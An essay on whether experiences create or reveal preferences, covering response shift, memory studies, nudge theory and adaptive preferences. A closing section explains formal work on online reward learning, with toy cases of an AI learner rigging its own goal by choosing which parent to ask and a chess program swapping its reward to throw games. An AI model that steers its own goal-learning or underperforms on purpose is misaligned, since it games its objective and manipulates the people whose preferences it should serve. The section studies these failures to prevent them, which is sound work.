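People with serious health conditions, from paraplegia to cancer, consistently rate their wellbeing higher than healthy people imagine theirs would be with the same condition. Villiger (2024), in *Transformative Experience*, mentions the proposed explanation that healthy people cannot know what the illness is like until they have it. The patients may also have changed how they judge their lives.

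Health researchers call this second possibility "response shift". In 1999 Mirjam Sprangers and Carolyn Schwartz defined it as a change in what a person's self-evaluation means, and divided it into three parts:

- **A changed scale (recalibration).** A patient who called her pain 7 out of 10 before a kidney stone may now call the same pain 4.
- **Changed priorities (reprioritization).** She may care more about her family and less about her career than she used to.
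- **A changed concept (reconceptualization).** "Quality of life" may have meant physical fitness to her, and now mean having people around her.

Only the scale change clearly leaves her preferences alone, since it affects just the number she reports. If her priorities changed, the original problem returns, because the illness may have either created a preference or revealed one. It may have given her a new concern for her family, or she may have always cared about them most but let work crowd them out. She may also have lowered her hopes to fit what her illness allows, which would make her new preference adaptive.

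The usual way to look for a changed scale is the "then-test". After treatment, patients rate how they are now and also rate again how they were before it. They aren't supposed to recall the old score, only to judge the old state by today's standards. Here is an invented patient who rates her quality of life from 0 to 10:

| | Score |
|---|---|
| Before treatment | 6 |
| After treatment, how she is now | 6 |
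| After treatment, how she was before (the then-test) | 4 |

Comparing the patient's ratings from before and after treatment gives 6 − 6 = 0, so the treatment seems useless. The then-test instead compares her current rating with her retrospective rating of her earlier state, which gives an improvement of 6 − 4 = 2 on her present scale. Researchers attribute the difference between her two ratings of that earlier state, 4 − 6 = −2, to recalibration.

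The then-test's arithmetic works only if the patient's priorities haven't changed. Suppose she rates her life by averaging her scores for mobility and closeness to her family. Before treatment these are 8 and 4, so she rates her life 6. If she later gives closeness three-quarters of the weight, she will re-rate the same past as 5 (a quarter of 8 plus three-quarters of 4). The then-test shows a shift of −1, even though she still scores any given level of mobility or closeness the same way. The new rating doesn't show whether the illness created the new weights or let her admit to weights she already had.

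She also has to remember her past state. Patients often infer how they were from how they are now and from how much they believe the treatment should have helped. A woman who had an unpleasant operation may assume that she must have been in poor health before it. Her then-test score would fall to 4 even if neither her health nor her scale had changed, and the researcher would record a 2-point benefit that never happened.

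Recent reviews suggest that response shifts are common but mostly modest. *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures* covers 150 studies published before 2021. Researchers found a response shift in 130 of them, but in only about 16% of the 4,868 effects they tested. Typical scale changes were 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations, and typical changes in priorities or concepts rarely exceeded 0.15.

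Some of these figures come from methods other than the then-test, such as statistical models that check whether the relationships between patients' answers change after an illness. For example, if answers about pain used to track patients' overall scores closely and no longer do, pain may have become less important to them. These models don't rely on memory, but the same pattern could appear because patients now understand the question differently. In 2021 Véronique Sébille and colleagues reviewed the available methods and stressed that each depends on assumptions that rule out alternative explanations.

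The small averages are some evidence that illness doesn't routinely transform what people care about. They are weaker evidence about any one patient, because patients' priorities can move in opposite directions and cancel out in the average. Health questionnaires also mainly cover things like pain, fatigue and mobility, so they could miss a religious conversion.

### What people remember wanting

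After a treatment, some people say "I always wanted this", and others say "I became someone else". Several experiments suggest that people often don't remember their earlier preferences well, which would make both statements less useful.

In 1973 George Goethals and Richard Reckman asked high school students for their views on busing children to integrate schools. Some days later, the students discussed the subject in groups that included a persuasive peer working for the researchers, and many changed their minds. Goethals and Reckman then asked them to recall their original answers and said they would check the answers. The students remembered their old views as much closer to their new ones than they had actually been.

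Gregory Markus found a similar pattern over a longer period. Americans who had given their political views in 1973 tried in 1982 to recall what they had said. Their recollections were generally closer to their 1982 views than to their 1973 answers. We should therefore expect people with a new preference to often say they have always had it.

People can also exaggerate how much they have changed. In 1984 Michael Conway and Michael Ross randomly assigned students to a study-skills course or a waiting list. Afterwards, students who had taken the course remembered their initial self-ratings as lower than they had been, while those on the waiting list showed no such bias. The course did not improve grades. Even if it had given students a stricter standard for judging their skills, that would not excuse the error, because they were asked to recall their earlier ratings rather than judge their old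 skills again.

Ross later proposed that people reconstruct their pasts by starting from the present and applying a theory about whether they have probably changed. Most people assume that their political views are stable and so remember too little change, while students who sign up for a course expect it to work and so remember too much. If he is right, hearing all her life that children change everything may be part of why a new parent says she became someone else. A convert whose religion teaches that he was searching all along may likewise say that he always wanted this.

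These experiments concern attitudes and self-assessed skills, and people may remember a deep longing better than an opinion about busing. The errors were also averages, so some people must have remembered accurately. Evidence from before the treatment, like the economics student's diary, can also support what people say afterwards. A woman's claim that she always wanted children is more credible if she turned down a job for that reason before the treatment.

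The reasons people give have similar limits. Petersen and colleagues interviewed some of their final-term students after the games, and one said that if you have the money, "you don't really have any incentive to share". The researchers took such comments as a sign that business students had absorbed the economic model of a rational person. But they interviewed no first-term students, so this student might have said the same in his first term.

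A before-and-after study like Girardi and colleagues' could measure this problem with little extra work. In December, researchers would ask both the economics students and the nutrition students to recall their September answers, and compare the recollections with the originals. If the economics students remembered their answers as more selfish than they were, their claims that the course had only revealed their selfishness would deserve less weight. If they remembered accurately, researchers would have more reason to trust their accounts of what they chose in September, though not yet their accounts of what had been holding them back.

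## How to judge an outcome when the judge has changed

Suppose the economics student remembers September accurately and says in December that she is better off. The weight her verdict deserves depends on what the course did to her.

She could live in two ways, sharing freely or looking after herself first. Each way gets an invented score from 0 to 10, based on what she really cares about at the time.

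| | Sharing, by September values | Self first, by September values | Sharing, by December values | Self first, by December values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story A (revelation) | 4 | 7 | 4 | 7 |
| Story B (creation) | 7 | 4 | 4 | 7 |

In both stories, she reports in December that her life has gone from a 4 to a 7. In story A, this is true even by the values she had in September, when guilt and confusion kept her from acting on them, so the course served her. In story B, her life improved only by the values the course gave her. In September she scored her old life at 7 and would have scored her new one at 4. If we score each life by the values she held while living it, her score stayed at 7.

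For approval to be evidence that a treatment helped, people must approve less often of treatments that don't help. Suppose 90% of the people a course helps approve of it afterwards, and so do 30% of the people it harms. Then a student's approval triples the odds that it helped her. If 90% of both groups approve, her approval doesn't change the odds. The vampire's bite is the extreme case, because every bitten student approved of it.

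People can regret a preference that was created in them. Cigarettes create a craving, for example, and many smokers wish they had never started. So when someone does approve of what she has become, her approval is some evidence in favor of the change, though not conclusive. Approval is also inconclusive when a treatment reveals a preference, because the treatment can unblock a wish that the person had good reason to hold back.

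### Better off, as judged by themselves

In *Nudge* (2008), the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein recommend that governments and employers steer people's choices without removing options or significantly changing incentives. A cafeteria can nudge people towards fruit by putting it at the front, but banning cake would not be a nudge. Thaler and Sunstein want nudges to make people better off "as judged by themselves".

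The philosopher Richard Pettigrew (2023), in *Nudging for changing selves*, considers a nudge legitimate if the person would assent to it afterwards, given unlimited time to reflect, all the relevant evidence, and no biases or limits on her reasoning. Whoever plans the nudge has to work out what she would answer without asking her. Some people would rather make their own mistakes than be steered, so the planner also has to consider whether she would be glad of the nudge itself, not only of the choice it led to.

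Even if nobody's values change, the planner may have to settle a philosophical dispute before judging a nudge. Suppose an employee pays £140 a month into her pension, and an official could nudge her into paying £200. She would rather keep the £60, because she cares much less about her life in retirement than about her life now. An idealised, fully rational version of her would welcome the nudge if caring less about the future is irrational, and object if it is rational. Theorists disagree about whether it is, and Pettigrew would nearly always go by the employee's own view of what is rational.

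Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, divides nudges into three classes, according to what people wanted beforehand.

When a person's preferences were clear before treatment, their approval afterwards is a good test of the outcome. Luke has heart disease and wants to take his medication, but he forgets. His doctor reminds him by text message, he takes the pills, and he is glad. His approval matches what he wanted before the reminders began.

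**Self-control problems.** Ted smokes, wishes he had never started, and can't quit. The government puts graphic pictures of lung disease on cigarette packets, and Ted can't bear to look at them. He quits and is glad. He had conflicting preferences about smoking, but he already endorsed the one for quitting before he saw the pictures, so the test works here too.

People's preferences can depend on how they are nudged. Mary's employer enrols her in a cheap health plan with limited cover, and she prefers it to the alternatives. If she had started out in an expensive plan with better cover, she would have preferred that one. Thomas is seriously ill and unsure whether to have an operation. He agrees to it if his doctor stresses what he could lose by refusing, but refuses if the doctor stresses what he could lose by going ahead. Either way, Mary and Thomas are content afterwards.

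Sunstein accepts that a planner can't use the test to decide which way to nudge Mary or Thomas. The test still excludes outcomes that they would dislike, but he thinks that to choose among the rest, the planner must inquire directly into their welfare or look at what informed people choose when they have to decide for themselves. He is also uneasy about planners who pass the test by altering preferences, and quotes the end of *1984*, where Winston Smith loves Big Brother.

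How much this matters depends on how many nudges fall in each class. Sunstein asked about 200 people online whether they had any issue of self-control, and 70% said they did. In a reply, the economist Robert Sugden objects that the question covered any issue, large or small, in any part of life, and opened by telling respondents that many people have one, which is itself a nudge. He would rather count how many people use tools to restrain themselves. A British betting firm let its 2.7 million online users lock themselves out of their accounts, and they locked about 3,000 a week. That weekly rate is one account in 900, and most customers may not have a gambling problem. Neither Sunstein's survey nor the betting figure is a good measure of how common self-control problems are.

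It can also be hard to tell which class a case belongs to. Sunstein describes Jonathan, who liked talking on his phone while driving until some vivid warnings put him off. Now he can't imagine why anyone would do it. Sunstein treats this as a changed preference, but Jonathan presumably always wanted to stay alive, and the warnings may only have taught him how dangerous it is to talk on the phone while driving. In that case he belongs with Luke. We can't tell from his behaviour or his gratitude whether the warnings created a preference or revealed one.

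### When people would be content either way

Paul and Sunstein first applied this worry to life-changing experiences in a 2019 paper. In a later law journal article, *As Judged by Themselves* (2025), they argue that the test has no unique answer for decisions about such experiences, because people might be happy with their choice whichever way they went. They suggest that a direct measure of welfare could break the tie, but see serious problems of incommensurability, meaning that there may be no common scale on which to compare the two lives.

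In Pettigrew's version of the problem, a man is deciding whether to adopt a child. He prefers to remain child-free because he values his friendships, his volunteering and the money he can give away. He also knows from talking to parents that if he adopted, he would probably bond with the child and prefer that life. If the government nudges him into adopting, he will be glad, and the nudge passes the test. Yet the government has steered him away from what he wanted, knowing that adopting would change what he wants.

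The philosopher Elizabeth Harman calls the private version of this "I'll be glad I did it" reasoning. It can justify going for a run on a cold evening, but it works much less well for Deborah, in Pettigrew's adaptation of one of Harman's cases. Deborah has a virus that would give a child conceived now a very high chance of aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, there is no risk. But if she conceives now, she will be glad she did, because she will love that particular child and won't wish for a different one. Her later gladness is not a reason to conceive now.

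Requiring approval both before and after is an obvious repair, but it doesn't handle every case. It blocks the nudge towards adoption, since the man doesn't want to adopt beforehand, and it blocks Deborah's case, since she doesn't want to conceive now. Pettigrew's counterexample is someone who expects to enjoy either life a great deal and slightly prefers parenthood. If he adopts, his life will come to seem barely worthwhile to him, although a life without the child would seem even worse. He would approve of adopting both before and after, yet he would have done much better to remain child-free. The test misses this because it checks only which option he prefers, not how good either option is.

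Sugden disagrees with Sunstein at an earlier step. He thinks nudges usually change the context, which people's preferences already depend on, rather than the preferences themselves. Suppose Thomas agrees to the operation after his doctor stresses the benefits. Shortly before surgery, he reads a medical website that stresses the risks, and he may now wish he had refused. So we can't assume he will be content with whatever he chose. Someone applying the test has to decide which of his judgements counts, and Sugden thinks this is why Thaler and Sunstein need latent preferences, the ones Thomas would have if he made no errors. Sugden calls that concept "psychologically ungrounded", for the reasons he gave with Infante and Lecouteux.

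This objection is a good one when the judgement depends on framing, as Thomas's does, but it is weaker for parenthood. A father who reads an article about the costs of raising children may be upset for an evening, but he is unlikely to stop preferring a life with his daughter.

Hausman agrees that many nudges shape preferences, so people may be equally satisfied whichever way a planner steers them. He proposes that planners stop using people's approval, or their purified preferences, as the standard and rely instead on rules of thumb about what is usually good for people. For example, fruit is a healthier dessert than chocolate mousse, being healthier is good, and mousse has no generally important advantage in other respects. These rules don't show that fruit is better for any particular customer, and Hausman doesn't think they would justify banning the mousse. But he thinks they justify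 putting the fruit in front, because anyone who wants the mousse can still take it.

The standard in this approach doesn't depend on the judge, so it no longer matters that she has changed. This seems sensible for desserts and pensions. But no rule of thumb about having children is as uncontroversial as "fruit is healthier than mousse", and a new parent can't opt out the next day. Hausman's proposal covers choices where most people agree about what is good, and most of the hardest cases of changed preferences lack that agreement.

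### Adding up a person's selves

In *Choosing for changing selves I*, Pettigrew recalls that he wrote a book about such decisions after spending a long time trying to decide whether to adopt a child. He proposes treating a person as a collective of past, present and future selves, who may want different things. The present self decides for them all, much as a government decides for citizens who disagree.

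To compare two options, the present self first describes the whole life that would follow from each. Every self in that life gives it a number, which Pettigrew calls a local utility and which measures how much that self values the life as a whole. The present self also gives each self a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The score of a life, its global utility, is the weighted sum:

score = (weight of self 1 × utility for self 1) + (weight of self 2 × utility for self 2) + …

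The present self then chooses the life with the highest score. If an option could lead to several lives, he multiplies each score by how likely he now thinks that life is and adds up the results.

For the man who would be happy as a parent, Pettigrew suggests these utilities:

| | Child-free life | Life as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Before deciding | 12 | 8 |
| Afterwards, if he adopts | 4 | 128 |
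| Afterwards, if he doesn't | 12 | 8 |

Only the selves who would exist in a life contribute to its score. The present self and the later self in the child-free life both give that life 12, so it scores 12 whatever the weights. The present self gives parenthood 8, and the later self in that life gives it 128. If the present self gives himself three-quarters of the weight, parenthood scores (3/4 × 8) + (1/4 × 128) = 38. That is higher than 12, so he should adopt, even though he currently prefers not to.

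For the man who would be unhappy as a parent, the present self gives 120 to the child-free life and 128 to parenthood. If he adopts, his later self will give parenthood only 12. With the same weights, parenthood scores (3/4 × 128) + (1/4 × 12) = 99 and the child-free life scores 120, so he shouldn't adopt. Asking for approval before and after gave the wrong answer in this case.

Pettigrew turns this into a new test for nudges. A nudge is legitimate if the person's global utilities favour it both before and after the nudge, using the weights the person gives his selves at each time. The nudge towards happy parenthood passes, which is a little awkward because Pettigrew introduced it as one that the original test wrongly approved. Pettigrew can answer that the man's present wishes were never the only ones that mattered, since the man was deciding for his later selves as well. But that answer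 probably won't persuade anyone who thought the government should not steer him into adoption.

#### What the weights and the scale decide

With these numbers, the weights hardly matter. The man should adopt unless he gives his later self less than a thirtieth of the total weight, because 128 is so much bigger than the other numbers. But in standard decision theory, we can multiply all of someone's utilities by the same positive number and they will still describe the same preferences. If we divide the parent's 4 and 128 by eight, we get 0.5 and 16. He would make exactly the same choices as before, yet the score for adopting changes a lot:

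| Weight on the later self | Parenthood, if he gives it 128 | Parenthood, if he gives it 16 | Child-free life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10.4 | 8.2 | 12 |
| 25% | 38 | 10 | 12 |
| 60% | 80 | 12.8 | 12 |

If his later self gets 25% of the weight, he should adopt on the larger scale but not on the smaller one, where the later self would need more than half the weight. So the decision depends on how the later self's scale compares with the present self's, and no choice that either self makes on his own would show how they compare.

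Comparing a person's earlier and later selves may be easier than comparing two strangers, since the selves share a body and many memories. But the evidence on response shift suggests that the scales people use to rate their lives can change after a serious illness, and parenthood might change them too. L. A. Paul raises a more basic objection, that nobody can adequately predict how they would value things after an experience unlike any they have had. If she is right, the man can't fill in the second row of the first table.

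Pettigrew sets some limits on the weights. A person normally has to give every self some weight, because he is deciding for all of them. He can ignore a self whose values he finds morally abhorrent, as a vegetarian might ignore a past self who valued eating meat. He may owe extra weight to a past self whose sacrifices he now benefits from, or to the future selves whom the decision affects most. Within these limits he can choose the weights, and he may favour the selves who resemble him.

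The philosopher Susanne Burri (2022) criticizes this freedom in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*. She discusses Pettigrew's example of Fernando, who can join a pension scheme that will irrevocably give 10% of his pension to effective charities. He wants to join, but he knows that when he retires he'll want to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. Pettigrew argues that Fernando can reasonably join, because his present self is closer to him than his retired self.

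Burri then imagines Fernanda, who wants the portraits now and will want to give to charity later. By the same reasoning, she should commit the money to portraits. Burri thinks it at least as reasonable for Fernanda to give more weight to her later values because they are morally better. Pettigrew's method allows this, but Burri complains that it allows almost anything, since a person can usually find weights that support whatever she has already decided. Burri still recommends the book, because she doubts that any work in decision theory could do much better.

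Requiring the weights to add up to 1 is a problem when one life contains more selves than another. Suppose an operation would add ten fairly good years to a very good life. If every self gets equal weight, the extra selves lower the average, which implies that the person should refuse the operation. Pettigrew acknowledges that this requirement becomes implausible in such cases.

Despite these problems, the method gives a clear result for the economics student. In story A, her September and December selves both score the self-first life at 7 and the sharing life at 4, so she is better off taking the course whatever the weights. In story B, if she doesn't take the course, both selves score the sharing life at 7. If she does, her September self scores the new life at 4 and her December self scores it at 7. The average is then below 7 as long as her September self has any weight, so the course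 makes her worse off even though she approves of it.

The general lesson seems right even if the exact numbers are doubtful. When a treatment replaces a preference, the person must gain enough from the new one to make up for what the earlier self lost, so being equally content afterwards isn't sufficient. Parenthood might meet this standard for the first man. But using the method requires knowing what the student really wanted in September, which her choices don't show.

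Many people have never set any weights. Pettigrew would allow a planner to nudge them only with strong evidence that, both before and after the nudge, they would set weights that favour it. The planner could look at a person's past choices, what she says about her future self, and the choices and statements of people like her. For instance, if a man says he doesn't recognise himself in the parent he would become, he will probably give that parent little weight. Pettigrew concedes that such knowledge is hard to get.

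### Preferences that fit the available options

A lack of options can be a treatment that changes what people want. In Aesop's fable, a fox can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used the fable in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to describe adaptive preferences. In his account, an unconscious drive to escape the frustration of wanting what we can't have makes us stop wanting it. He asked why satisfying people's wants should be the measure of a just society if a lack of options has already shaped those wants.

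Elster distinguished adaptive preference formation from two healthier processes. One is character planning, in which people deliberately train themselves to want what they can get, as the Stoics recommended. The other is learning from experience. A fox who has eaten the grapes and found them sour won't want them when someone brings a ladder, but a fox with an adaptive preference probably will.

As with the man who loved Johnny Cash, the reversal doesn't show whether the fox wanted the grapes all along and hid this from himself, or stopped wanting them and then started again.

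The philosopher Martha Nussbaum made adaptive preferences central to the debate about development policy. In *Women and Human Development* (2000) she describes women in a desert area of southern India who were severely malnourished and had no reliable clean water. They apparently felt no anger about this, because they knew no other way of life. After a government programme encouraged them to think about their situation, they began to demand clean water, electricity and a visiting health worker.

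If we judged the programme by satisfaction alone, it might look like a failure, since it made contented people discontented. Nussbaum concludes that satisfaction is the wrong measure, and instead uses a list of things every person should be able to do and be, including living a life of normal length in good health. By that standard, it hardly matters whether the programme created the women's wish for clean water or revealed it, because clean water is good for them in either case. She accepts some adaptation. Children who want to fly like birds, for example, are probably better off when they give this up.

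Serene Khader, in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), keeps a standard of basic flourishing but is more cautious about diagnosing people. For her, a preference is inappropriately adaptive if it is inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, was formed in conditions that were bad for flourishing, and is one we would expect to change in better conditions. She warns against assuming that people with such preferences can't think for themselves. A woman who gives the best food to her husband and sons may do so because it is the only way she can get some security, not because she thinks she deserves less. In that case her values haven't adapted to her circumstances, and a safe income of her own would change what she does without changing what she wants.

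In a 2009 article defending adaptive preferences, Donald Bruckner argued that a person generally has reason to pursue a preference she would endorse on reflection, even if she has it only because other options were closed to her. This fits ordinary cases well. A woman who grew up far from the sea and loves hill walking might have loved sailing if she had lived on the coast, but nobody thinks she should distrust her enjoyment of the hills.

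The difficulty is that the person reflecting has already adapted. If the women in Nussbaum's example had reflected before the programme and endorsed their situation, Bruckner's view would seem to imply that they had reason to accept it. He could answer that proper reflection requires information, and that the women didn't know how other people lived. But not every case involves missing information, since the bitten students know what it is like to be human.

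In a 2017 article, Rosa Terlazzo argues that the same adaptive preference can be both good and bad for a person, depending on the time from which we judge it. Once an experience has transformed someone, getting what she now wants may be better for her than getting what she would otherwise have wanted. But judged from before the experience, a different transformation may have been better for her. This seems to me the most helpful view of the dispute, because the two judgements guide different decisions. A government deciding whether to let girls leave school at eleven should judge from the earlier time, while a social worker talking to a contented woman of fifty who left at that age should mostly judge from the later one.

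### Every preference has a cause

We shouldn't dismiss a preference just because a treatment created it, since all preferences came from somewhere. If the economics course gave the student her selfishness, her parents or friends probably gave her the generosity it displaced. If having an outside cause discredited a preference, we would have to discard the values she held in September, before the course, along with those she held in December, after it, and we would have no values left by which to criticise the course.

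Pettigrew makes a similar point about autonomy. Someone might object that officials who nudge a man into parenthood help shape his aims in life, but families, friends, schools and the media shape everyone's aims too. Many liberals, following the philosopher Gerald Dworkin, therefore require only that a person endorse his aims when he reflects on them and on how he came to have them. The happy parent endorses his, so by this standard the nudge respects his autonomy.

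Pettigrew still thinks it would be wrong if the man hadn't set his weights but would have set them in favour of remaining child-free, because it was the government that influenced him. He thinks letting officials shape what citizens want is dangerous for the same reason as putting party propaganda in schools. On this view, a change could be acceptable if a friend caused it and unacceptable if a ministry did, even though the resulting preference would be identical.

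Requiring people to reflect on how they came to want something may be more demanding than Pettigrew allows, because some preferences wouldn't survive it. An MIT student who learned that her social security number had raised her offer for a keyboard would probably want to reconsider, but a mother who learns that hormones contributed to her love for her baby won't love him any less. So telling people what a treatment did to them, and then asking whether they still approve, is a better test than asking for approval alone. It would not help with the most thorough treatments, which can make people approve even when they know everything the treatment did to them.

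Fabian and Dold (2022), in *Agentic preferences*, look at how a preference developed instead of whether the person assents to it afterwards. They worry that relying on later assent would permit manipulation. Their example is cafeteria plates. Some researchers recommend smaller plates, arguing that large ones trick people into taking too much food, and report that customers are just as satisfied. But people also use a plate to judge how much it is normal to eat, so the small plate may introduce a bias where there was none, and equal satisfaction doesn't show which plate distorts people's choices.

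Fabian and Dold would trust preferences that people develop by trying something, noticing how it feels, and adjusting. Suppose a woman who wants to be an astronaut joins a gymnastics club and takes a course in astrochemistry. She loves the course but skips the gym. If skipping it makes her miserable, she may really want to be an astronaut and need a different kind of training. If it doesn't bother her, a research job on the ground may suit her better. Even if her wish for that job is entirely new, it could still be her own, because she developed it by trying things and noticing how they felt.

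This helps explain why the way a preference is created might matter. A term of lectures and arguments with friends gives a student many chances to notice that a new way of living makes her unhappy, and to go back, while a bite gives her none. But the approach relies on feelings as feedback, and some treatments act on feelings directly. If a brain stimulator makes one singer's music deeply moving, the pleasure of listening is no longer independent evidence that the music suits the listener.

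Others emphasize who decides. Farbod Akhlaghi proposed in 2023 that people have a right to "revelatory autonomy", roughly a right to find out for themselves who they will become, and that others may interfere in a transformative choice only when something outweighs that right. *Is There a Right to Revelatory Autonomy?* (2025) disputes every part of his account. If the right does exist, officials violate it when they push a man into parenthood, but he doesn't when he chooses to adopt. Both routes could create the same new preference, so the right wouldn't make creating preferences wrong in itself.

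To find out whether creating a preference is ever worse in itself than revealing one, we need a case where nothing else differs. The man who tried sailing comes close, if the weekend created his preference for it over golf. He went by choice, nobody manipulated him, and he gave up nothing he cared about. It is hard to see why he or anyone else should regret the change.

Creating a preference plausibly looks bad when it comes with something else bad, such as the loss of an earlier preference, a lack of consent, or a creator who profits from the result. Revealing a preference can share some of these faults. A salesman who gets a recovering alcoholic drunk to sell him more drink wrongs him without creating a new desire. Someone who thinks that a good life expresses who a person already is might still prefer revelation, but this view would count heavily against childhood, which creates more preferences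 than any course or drug.

Consent can also justify replacing a preference. Suppose the economics student signed up because she was tired of people taking advantage of her and wanted to become tougher. In that case she had a meta-preference for losing some of her generosity, and even in story B the course gave her something she wanted in September. Her consent carries less weight if she couldn't have known how far the change would go. She might have wanted to stop lending out her notes but been horrified to learn that by December she would no longer visit a friend in hospital.

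## Formal models of a learner that can change what it learns

An AI system that learns its goal by asking people may be able to influence their answers. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) defined mathematically when such a system is finding out its goal and when it is choosing one. Their distinction is the closest counterpart in AI research to the one between revealing and creating a preference.

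"Online" means that the system learns its reward function while acting on it. Its score depends on which reward function it learns as well as how well it satisfies that function, so it can score higher by steering its learning towards a reward function that is easy to satisfy.

### Asking a parent which career to want

In Armstrong and colleagues' main example, a child can't decide whether to want to be a banker or a doctor. She asks one parent, and the answer determines which she wants. Banking is the easier goal, so she will score 10 if she ends up wanting to be a banker and 1 if she ends up wanting to be a doctor.

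Suppose her parents agree about which career is right for her, but she doesn't know which one. The answer exists before she asks, and either parent would give the same one, so asking reveals it.

Now suppose she knows that her mother will say "banker" and her father will say "doctor". If she wants a high score, she will ask her mother. She has then picked her own goal by picking whom to ask, though she appears to be asking for advice.

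In a third version, each parent is equally likely to name either career, whatever the other would say. The child can't make banking a more likely answer, because its probability is 50% whichever parent she asks. But if her parents would give different answers, her choice of parent still determines which career she will want.

In all three versions, the child might ask her mother, hear "banker" and set out to become one. Someone who overheard the conversation couldn't tell which version it was, because the versions differ in what her father might have said and in what she knew beforehand.

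### Uninfluenceable and unriggable learning

Armstrong and colleagues define a learning process as a rule, P(R | h), that assigns a probability to each reward function R, given a complete history h of what the learner did and observed. The child's rule gives the banker reward function a probability of 1 after any history in which a parent said "banker".

A learning process is uninfluenceable if the world fixes the right answer and the learner's actions only provide evidence about it:

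P(R | h) = sum over all possible worlds w of P(R | w) × P(w | h)

The first term on the right is the probability that R is the correct reward function if w is the actual world, and the learner's actions don't appear in it. The second term is the learner's estimate of which world it is in. The learner updates this estimate by Bayes' rule, as it would for any other fact. When the parents agree, there are two possible worlds, and hearing "banker" rules out one of them.

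A learning process is unriggable if it meets a weaker condition. Take all the histories that could follow from a policy (a rule for choosing actions), and average the reward functions the learner would end up with, weighting each history by its probability. The result must not depend on the policy:

sum over all histories h of P(h | policy) × (average reward function after h) = the same for every policy

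This has to hold from every point in the history onwards. In the third version, the average is half banker and half doctor whichever parent the child asks, so the process is unriggable. In the second version, the average is all banker if she asks her mother and all doctor if she asks her father, so the process is riggable.

| What the parents would say | Uninfluenceable? | Unriggable? |
|---|---|---|
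| The same career, but she doesn't know which | Yes | Yes |
| All four combinations are equally likely | No | Yes |
| She knows that her mother will say banker and her father doctor | No | No |

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the middle row shows that an unriggable process can be influenceable. In one possible world, the mother would say "banker" and the father would say "doctor". If the child asks her mother, she hears "banker" and becomes certain that banker is right. What she heard is consistent with this world, so banker must be right in it. But if she asks her father instead, she hears "doctor", and by the same reasoning doctor must be right in it. Both can't be right, so her answer doesn't come from a fact about the world.

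A riggable process can make a learner do things that are bad by every standard it might adopt. Suppose the child knows what each parent will say, and loses a point by asking her mother. Asking her father would be better for either career, since she would score 10 instead of 9 as a banker and 1 instead of 0 as a doctor. She asks her mother anyway, because 9 as a banker beats 1 as a doctor. Armstrong and colleagues prove that a learner with an unriggable process never makes a sacrifice like this, and that any riggable process leads to one under some reassignment of its reward functions.

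### Losing at chess on purpose

Unriggable processes can still go badly wrong. In Armstrong and colleagues' second example, a coin flip decides whether a chess program plays white or black. Its reward function is meant to give it 1 point if its own side wins. Before the flip, the program can swap the reward functions for white and black, so that it scores when the other side wins.

The program has a 50% chance of wanting white to win whether or not it swaps, so the process is unriggable. But losing a chess game on purpose is much easier than winning one, so the program swaps and then throws the game. Swapping reverses its goal in every case, but the condition applies only to the average, which stays the same.

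Armstrong and colleagues also prove that for any unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one that gives the same average reward function after every history, as long as the set of possible worlds is large enough.

The theorem doesn't show that unriggable processes are safe. Two processes with the same averages lead to the same best behaviour, so a chess program with the uninfluenceable substitute would still lose on purpose. A process can also be uninfluenceable without tracking anything that a person wants. In the career example, if both parents would say "banker", the substitute reward function is one and a half times the banker reward minus half the doctor reward, which neither parent recommended.

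### What the answer would have been

Armstrong and colleagues describe a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable. Suppose we tell a system to maximise the reward function that someone writes down and puts in an envelope an hour from now. The system can write one itself and put it in the envelope. Suppose we instead tell it to maximise the function someone *would have* written if we had never switched it on. It then gains nothing by tampering with the envelope, because its own note is not evidence of what a person would have written.

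In general, the designer chooses a default policy. In each possible world, the correct reward function is the one that the original process would have reached if the learner had followed that default:

P(R | w) = sum over all histories h of P(h | default policy, w) × P(R | h)

They tested this on a small grid. One square north of the robot's starting point is money, worth 10 to a banker, and one square south is a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor. The robot's father is one square to the west and its mother is two squares to the east. Each move reduces the robot's reward by 0.1, and the first parent it reaches determines its goal. Until then, it gives each goal half weight.

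The standard robot uses this process unchanged. The counterfactual robot uses the default "go straight to your mother", so its correct goal is whatever its mother would say. Armstrong and colleagues score both robots by the mother's answer.

| What the parents would say | Standard robot, by its own count | Standard robot, by the mother's answer | Counterfactual robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor (known) | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
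| Both doctor (known) | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| The same career, but not known which | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, both robots know that the mother will say "banker". The counterfactual robot goes straight to the money. The standard robot walks to its mother first, because only hearing her answer can change its goal.

The second row is more worrying. The standard robot knows that either parent would tell it to be a doctor, so it avoids both. Until it asks, the money is still worth half of 10 to it, which is more than it could get as a doctor. In the third row, it asks its father because he is closer, and half the time its mother would have disagreed.

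These results show that the method stops the robot from influencing its goal, but not that the goal is right. The mother's answer is correct only because the designers chose a default that leads to her. If the default had led to the father, the counterfactual robot in the first row would have gone for the stethoscope.

### What a trial could tell the learner

The example of the economics student shows what data these definitions require. Suppose an AI tutor can either teach her economics or leave her alone, and will then adopt whatever preference she expresses in December as its goal. On the scale used earlier, she will express a selfishness of 7 if it teaches her and 3 if it doesn't.

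This process is riggable, and a randomized trial could show it. The tutor's choice changes the answer it can expect by 4 points, which is the average treatment effect. So an unriggable process is roughly one in which the learner's actions have no average treatment effect on what it learns.

Making the process uninfluenceable is harder, because someone has to specify which reward function is correct in each possible world. In story A, where the student was selfish all along, the tutor should arrive at 7 whether or not it teaches her. In story B, where the course makes her selfish, it should arrive at 3 if it is meant to serve what she wanted in September. Armstrong and colleagues assume that the learner already knows the causal structure and the probabilities, but outcome data don't supply that structure, by Paul and Healy's argument.

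The counterfactual method has the same problem. If the default is not to teach, the tutor adopts the answer the student would have given without the course, which is 3 in both stories. This protects her September values in story B, but in story A it makes the tutor act on her confusion and guilt.

Designers may also not want a fully uninfluenceable process. Armstrong and colleagues think that any process people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable, so designers who want to remove the learner's influence must work out a great deal in advance. They can't correct a mistake later without creating a way to change the process that the learner could also use.

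### The same behaviour fits any preferences

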